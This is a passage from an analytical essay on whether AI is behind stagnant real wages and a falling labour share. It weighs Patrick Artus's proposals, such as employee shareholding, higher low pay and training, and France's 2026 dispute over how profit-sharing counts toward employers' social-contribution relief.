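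Inflation is a more obvious reason for stagnant purchasing power. Warsh put it at 3.7% over twelve months, against a target of 2%. If prices had risen at the target rate and pay in dollars had grown as it did, real pay would have risen by more than 1.5%. In France, the CFDT trade union's economic analysis *Du pétrole ou des idées ?* (2026) blamed the war in the Middle East for higher inflation and weak real wages. The inflation rate doesn't show who gained, however. American unit labour costs rose by 1.4% over the four quarters to mid-2026, far less than consumer prices. The difference went to profits or to costs other than labour, such as imported energy.

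The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. The American wage share had been falling since 2001, two decades before most firms could have used a language model. Artus and Gravet point to faster growth in labour productivity since 2022. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the change to the beginning of 2023, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few firms can have reorganised their work that quickly. Measured from the end of 2019, productivity grew by 2.1% a year, the same as its average since 1947, so part of the later speed-up may have made up for a weak start to the decade. AI probably didn't start the speed-up, though it could have helped to sustain it.

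Artus has also given explanations that don't involve AI. In his February interview with Marty, he said that the American model puts companies' profitability above everything else, with few labour market rules and a weak competition policy that lets oligopolies form. Shareholders' capital earned 18% in the United States and 9% in the European Union. He attributed American growth to AI and to heavy spending by the richest 10%, while everyone else's incomes barely rose. American workers already had little bargaining power before AI, which makes it easier for firms to keep whatever AI saves them.

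### What job figures can show

Artus and Gravet cite American job figures for June to August 2026 to support their view of AI and labour. Employment fell by 37,000 in information and 20,000 in finance, where they think AI replaces workers. It rose by 80,000 in goods production and 61,000 in professional services, where they think AI enriches jobs, and by 91,000 in education and health, where they see little effect. They expect both the losses and the gains to grow, but they don't expect a net loss of jobs.

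Three months of figures by sector can't show this. Interest rates, government budgets and ordinary hiring cycles also affect employment, and the totals don't show which firms had adopted AI. Goods production includes construction in American statistics, so some of the new jobs may come from building data centres rather than from AI enriching anyone's tasks. Health care has been hiring for years as the population ages. A better test would compare workers before and after their firms adopted AI with similar workers at firms that had not.

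Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at the French statistics institute INSEE, offer stronger though still indirect evidence. They found that employment in the most exposed activities, especially computer programming, had been falling for two years in both France and the United States, while value added there was rising. Young people entering the profession appeared to bear most of the decline. Labour's share of value added fell in those activities unless pay per worker rose fast enough to compensate. AI is a plausible cause, but programming firms may also have been correcting earlier overhiring.

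A study of German firms by the research institute Ifo suggests that AI could lower wages, especially for the least experienced employees, according to Boursorama's *Les moins qualifiés en première ligne* (2026). *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) studies how better AI moves workers between jobs and changes both wages and the pay gaps between different kinds of labour. Total employment could therefore stay high while some workers lose a good deal. Warsh described the American labour market as consistent with full employment, with unemployment at 4.1%, but said he was concerned about recent graduates.

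Artus was more pessimistic about this in April than in September. In the April note, he thought AI would probably replace labour and could push workers out of the industries that use it into less skilled jobs elsewhere, which would also reduce AI's overall benefit to productivity. He expected AI to change the mix of jobs differently from the internet, which created many low-skilled jobs in transport and logistics, because the tasks AI can take over tend to be skilled.

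## How would Artus give workers more of the gains, and what could go wrong?

Artus does not appear to have proposed any remedy specific to AI. Most of the remedies he has endorsed date from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT launched. He meant them to address demanding shareholders and workers' weak bargaining power, and only some of what he proposed would apply to income from AI.

### European capitalism

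In 2018 Artus told Confrontations Europe that continental Europe needed its own form of capitalism, with patient owners who share risks and decisions with employees. Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian pension funds invest for the long term, he said, while American funds want quick results. Non-Europeans owned 45% of European companies, and he wanted long-term European investors to replace them. Europeans would first have to see owning shares as virtuous, even as a civic act. He complained that the European left still opposed share ownership, out of dislike of risk or for political reasons.

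He also wanted a fairer exchange between flexibility and security, in which employees who accept flexible hours and contracts get something back, such as money or training that leads to a qualification. He wanted shareholders and employees to talk to each other, too. Managers meet employees in works councils and shareholders in the boardroom, but employees and shareholders never meet. He proposed giving employees a substantial number of board seats and developing employee shareholding in all its forms.

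Employee shareholding fits badly with the rest of Artus's argument. His main complaint in 2018 was that workers already carry risks that belong to shareholders. Someone whose savings are in their employer's shares can lose their job and savings at once, so shares in other companies would suit his purpose better. An investor's nationality is also only a rough guide to how long it will wait for profits, because a French fund that clients judge every quarter will press for quick profits as hard as an American one.

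### Low pay, skills and taxes

Around the 2022 presidential election, Artus and Virard set out a programme for France in *Pour en finir avec le déclin* ("Putting an end to decline"). According to Braquet's *Note de lecture : Pour en finir avec le déclin*, they wanted pay and prices to take over part of the role of taxes and benefits. Industry-wide agreements would raise low pay in understaffed services such as home care, restaurants, shops, construction and transport. Customers would pay a little more, and taxes could fall in return.

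But everyone pays higher shop prices, whereas a benefit can go only to poor households. Institut de l'Entreprise's *Travailler et rémunérer en France* (2025), a report from a working group initiated by the employers' federation Medef, points out that French pensions, minimum benefits and the minimum wage rise with prices. Taxpayers would therefore still pay part of the bill. Employees on middling pay would lose most clearly, because they would face the higher prices without getting the pay rise or having their income linked to prices.

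In the book, Artus and Virard put the most emphasis on education and skills. They wanted more training for the unemployed, retraining for employees whose jobs were threatened as the mix of jobs changed, and far more apprentices, since France had 675,000 and Germany 1.4 million. Of these proposals, retraining is the closest to a policy for AI. France has since followed the advice on apprentices and had 915,000 by July 2024. But the Institut de l'Entreprise group blames part of the recent fall in French productivity on this growth, presumably because apprentices produce less while they learn.

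Artus and Virard would have dropped the recent cuts in taxes on income from capital. They also wanted shareholders to accept lower returns, so that more savings would go into productive investment and less into share buybacks. Artus was more hesitant when he wrote alone. In *Sur quelles questions faut-il construire un programme économique ?* (2022), high social contributions and production taxes seemed to him to harm jobs and industry. He condemned rents from property and inheritance but asked whether taxing wealth would discourage people from starting companies. He also left open whether low pay could rise without destroying low-skilled jobs, although the book's main proposal depends on the answer.

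Artus mostly leaves his position on competition policy implicit. In his February 2026 interview, he criticised the United States for letting oligopolies form, which suggests that he wants tougher enforcement, but he didn't propose a plan for the AI market.

### How far can pay rise?

Higher pay makes each sale less profitable, but it also gives customers more to spend. Artus (1989), in *De la rigueur salariale ou existe-t-il un salaire réel 'optimal' ?*, combined both effects in a theoretical model in which firms must plan without knowing future demand. He found that, under certain assumptions, a single real wage level maximises production capacity or expected employment.

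A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. A firm sells its product at €100, and each unit of capacity costs €20 whether or not the firm uses it. If labour costs €60 per unit, a sale leaves €40, so the firm adds capacity as long as it has at least a 50% chance of needing it. If labour costs €70, a sale leaves only €30, so the firm adds capacity only if that chance is at least 67%. Suppose that, when labour costs €60, the firm expects to sell anything from 80 to 120 units, with every figure equally likely. The table shows how much capacity it would build.

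| Labour cost per unit | Pay has no effect on demand | Each extra €5 adds 4 units of demand | Each extra €5 adds 2 units of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| €55 | 102.2 | 98.2 | 100.2 |
| €60 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| €65 | 97.1 | 101.1 | 99.1 |
| €70 | 93.3 | 101.3 | 97.3 |
| €75 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| €80 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 |

If workers spend most of a pay rise on domestic products, the best labour cost for employment is about €70. If they spend much of it on imports, the best level is about €55, so a rise from €60 reduces employment. A country that raises pay alone can therefore raise it less before losing jobs than a group of countries acting together.

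Below the optimum, a pay rise creates more jobs through higher demand than it destroys through lower profitability, and above it the reverse is true. (The abstract of the 1989 paper swaps the two cases, which would describe a minimum.) Wage restraint can thus destroy jobs, as can excessive pay. But the model gives no figure for France today, and the wage that is best for employment need not be best for workers' total income. In the third column, firms that used all their capacity would pay out more in total wages at €75 than at €70.

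### Slow and fast correction

Artus describes two ways out of wage austerity. In the slow one, employees get a growing share of each year's productivity gains. In the fast one, pay suddenly rises faster than productivity, and inflation and higher interest rates then threaten financial stability.

Suppose an hour of work produces €100, of which €60 goes to the worker, and productivity grows by 1.5% a year. If employees receive all of the extra €1.50, hourly pay rises by 2.5% in the first year, profit per hour stays at €40, and the labour share reaches 60.6%. At that pace it takes nine years to reach 65%. Getting there in one year would take a 10% pay rise and would push up labour costs per unit of output by more than 8%. Firms would have to accept much smaller profits or raise their prices.

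The slow correction is safer, but it needs productivity growth. The Institut de l'Entreprise group reports that productivity has grown since 2010 by 4% in France, 6% in the euro area and 19% in the United States. In the example above, giving employees all of those gains would have raised the labour share by about 1.5 points in France and 6.4 points in the United States. If AI doubled productivity growth from 1.5% to 3%, the correction would take about four and a half years instead of nine, as long as the gains stayed in firms where employees could bargain for them.

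### Which remedies would reach income from AI?

In the earlier example of AI income, AI cut a firm's wage bill from 65 to 45. The owners' income rose from 35 to 50 if tokens were cheap, or to 40 if they were expensive. With cheap tokens, the firm could raise its remaining employees' pay by a third and still leave the owners with 35. With expensive tokens, it could raise pay by only 11%, because the AI company takes 10 as its margin.

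Profit-sharing would replace only a small part of the wages workers lose. If the firm pays a tenth of its profits to employees, their bonuses rise from 3.5 to 5 with cheap tokens and to 4 with expensive ones. But employees as a group lose 20 in wages, and those who lost their jobs get no bonus. The AI company's margin is not part of the firm's profits, so profit-sharing in French firms that use AI would not give workers any of the rent earned by an American model producer. A higher rent would reduce the firm's profits and therefore the bonuses.

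Employees could get some of the rent from AI by owning shares. The Institut de l'Entreprise group proposes directing at least half of profit-sharing payments into retirement savings and, by default, investing at least half of the money paid into company savings plans in shares. It wants to give employees a stake in world growth, and a world share fund would hold many of the listed companies that profit from AI. But an employee with €10,000 in a fund that has a tenth of its money in AI companies gains only €200 if those shares rise by 20%. Share prices also already reflect the profits that investors expect, so people who buy now get an unusually high return only if the rent turns out larger than expected. Artus's European capitalism would help little here, because it would steer savings towards European companies and away from the foreign ones that earn the rent.

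Employee directors and patient owners can influence what a French firm does with the 15 it gains from cheap tokens, but not what an American AI company charges for them. Competition policy could lower that price. This would do little if tokens were already cheap, but a cut from 15 to 5 would move 10 from the AI company to the firm. Employees would then still need the bargaining power to claim some of that 10.

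French taxes on company profits would collect part of the gains of firms that use AI, but would largely miss the profits that foreign AI producers book abroad. Taxing capital income more heavily, as Artus and Virard suggested, would at least apply to the dividends that French residents receive from foreign AI companies.

Training helps regardless of who gets the rent, because people who lose their jobs need to find new ones. In the example, even the whole gain of 15 would not replace the 20 in lost wages unless some of those workers found new jobs. But Artus argued in April 2026 that AI tends to take over skilled tasks, which makes it harder to know what to train people for than it seemed in 2022.

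### Inflation and foreign competitors

Artus accepts much of the case against a general pay rise in France. In their 2022 book, he and Virard warned that it could restart a wage-price spiral and squeeze the margins firms needed to invest in digital technology and the energy transition. In his own note that year, Artus added that French companies' profits roughly matched what they needed to finance their investment. He therefore answers the inflation objection by limiting the rise to low pay, where it would add less to total costs.

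He gives a similar answer on competitiveness. As Braquet summarises it, French care workers and waiters don't compete directly with foreigners, so paying them more would not make French factories less competitive. This is only partly true, because factories buy services such as transport and construction. If these make up a tenth of a factory's costs and their price rises by 5%, its total costs rise by 0.5%. That is a modest handicap, but it matters more if competitors are holding pay down.

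Timbeau found sharper falls in labour's share in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands after 2022. A lower labour share gives German or Dutch firms more room to cut prices or invest, though it doesn't necessarily make them cheaper, since the cause may be higher prices rather than lower costs. That extra room is the best argument for raising pay in several countries at once. A joint rise would also keep more of the extra demand within the group, which in the 1989 model allows pay to go higher.

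### Is there enough to share?

The Institut de l'Entreprise group makes the more basic objection that French wages have stagnated because productivity has, not because labour's share has fallen. On this view, employees can gain little from dividing income differently. The group would rather lengthen working lives, raise working hours and shift some taxes from labour to consumption.

The report's cover lists Artus as a contributor, but the report is a group's work rather than his latest programme. Pairs of experts prepared each theme, the whole group debated it, and the report says that contributors do not necessarily agree with every proposal. Some of its positions conflict with what Artus wrote in 2022. He considered French income inequality before taxes and benefits very high, while the group calls it relatively contained. He and Virard wanted to raise low pay, while the group discusses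 ending the automatic indexation of the minimum wage.

Artus and the group are close on the central point, since he also treats France as an exception to wage austerity. The 1.5 points in the calculation above suggest that the group's objection is strong for France as a whole, but it is weaker for individual firms. The group calls a large distributable surplus an illusion, partly because big French companies earn much of their profit in faster-growing markets abroad. But those profits are real, and employees can bargain over them. If AI raises profits in some firms long before it lifts national productivity, those firms could have plenty to share while others have almost nothing.

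### The dispute over profit-sharing

Even the modest profit-sharing that France already has is now in dispute. French employers pay reduced social contributions on low wages. Les News Eco's *Budget de la Sécu* (2026) explains that employers can currently get different amounts of relief for two employees with the same total pay, because profit-sharing can reduce the contributions due. Article 7 of the social security budget for 2027 would include profit-sharing when calculating the relief.

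An employer who pays a worker €2,100 a month in wages plus €200 in profit-sharing currently gets more relief than one who pays €2,300 in wages, because the wage is lower. Under article 7 both would get the same relief.

The government expects the measure to bring in €3.7 billion. A parliamentary committee rejected it on 14 October, according to LCP's *Budget de la Sécu* (2026), but that vote was not final. In November, Arnal reported in *PLFSS 2027* (2026) that five employers' organisations wanted the government to reconsider. They put the cost of all the budget's measures affecting employers at more than €11 billion, or an average of €550 per employee a year.

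About 280 company heads, including those of Carrefour and Bouygues, then appealed to President Macron. They estimate that article 7 alone would cost €500 to €800 a year per employee, according to MoneyVox's *Crédit Mutuel CIC, Bouygues... Près de 300 patrons demandent la suppression* (2026), or €550 million to €880 million a year for the 1.1 million people they employ. They complain that if two firms paid the same wages, the one that shared more of its profits would pay more in contributions.

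They are right, but two firms with the same total pay would also at last get the same relief. Which comparison matters depends on whether profit-sharing comes on top of wages or replaces them. If it comes on top, article 7 would discourage firms from giving employees something extra. If it replaces wages, employees gain little from it and the state loses contributions. The Institut de l'Entreprise group wanted the government to find out by the end of 2026 whether smaller firms had used such schemes in place of pay rises, and thought that if they had, abolishing the schemes would be justified. Parliament has not waited for the answer. Deputies and senators failed to agree on the budget in late November, and the bill was due back in the Assemblée nationale in the first week of December.
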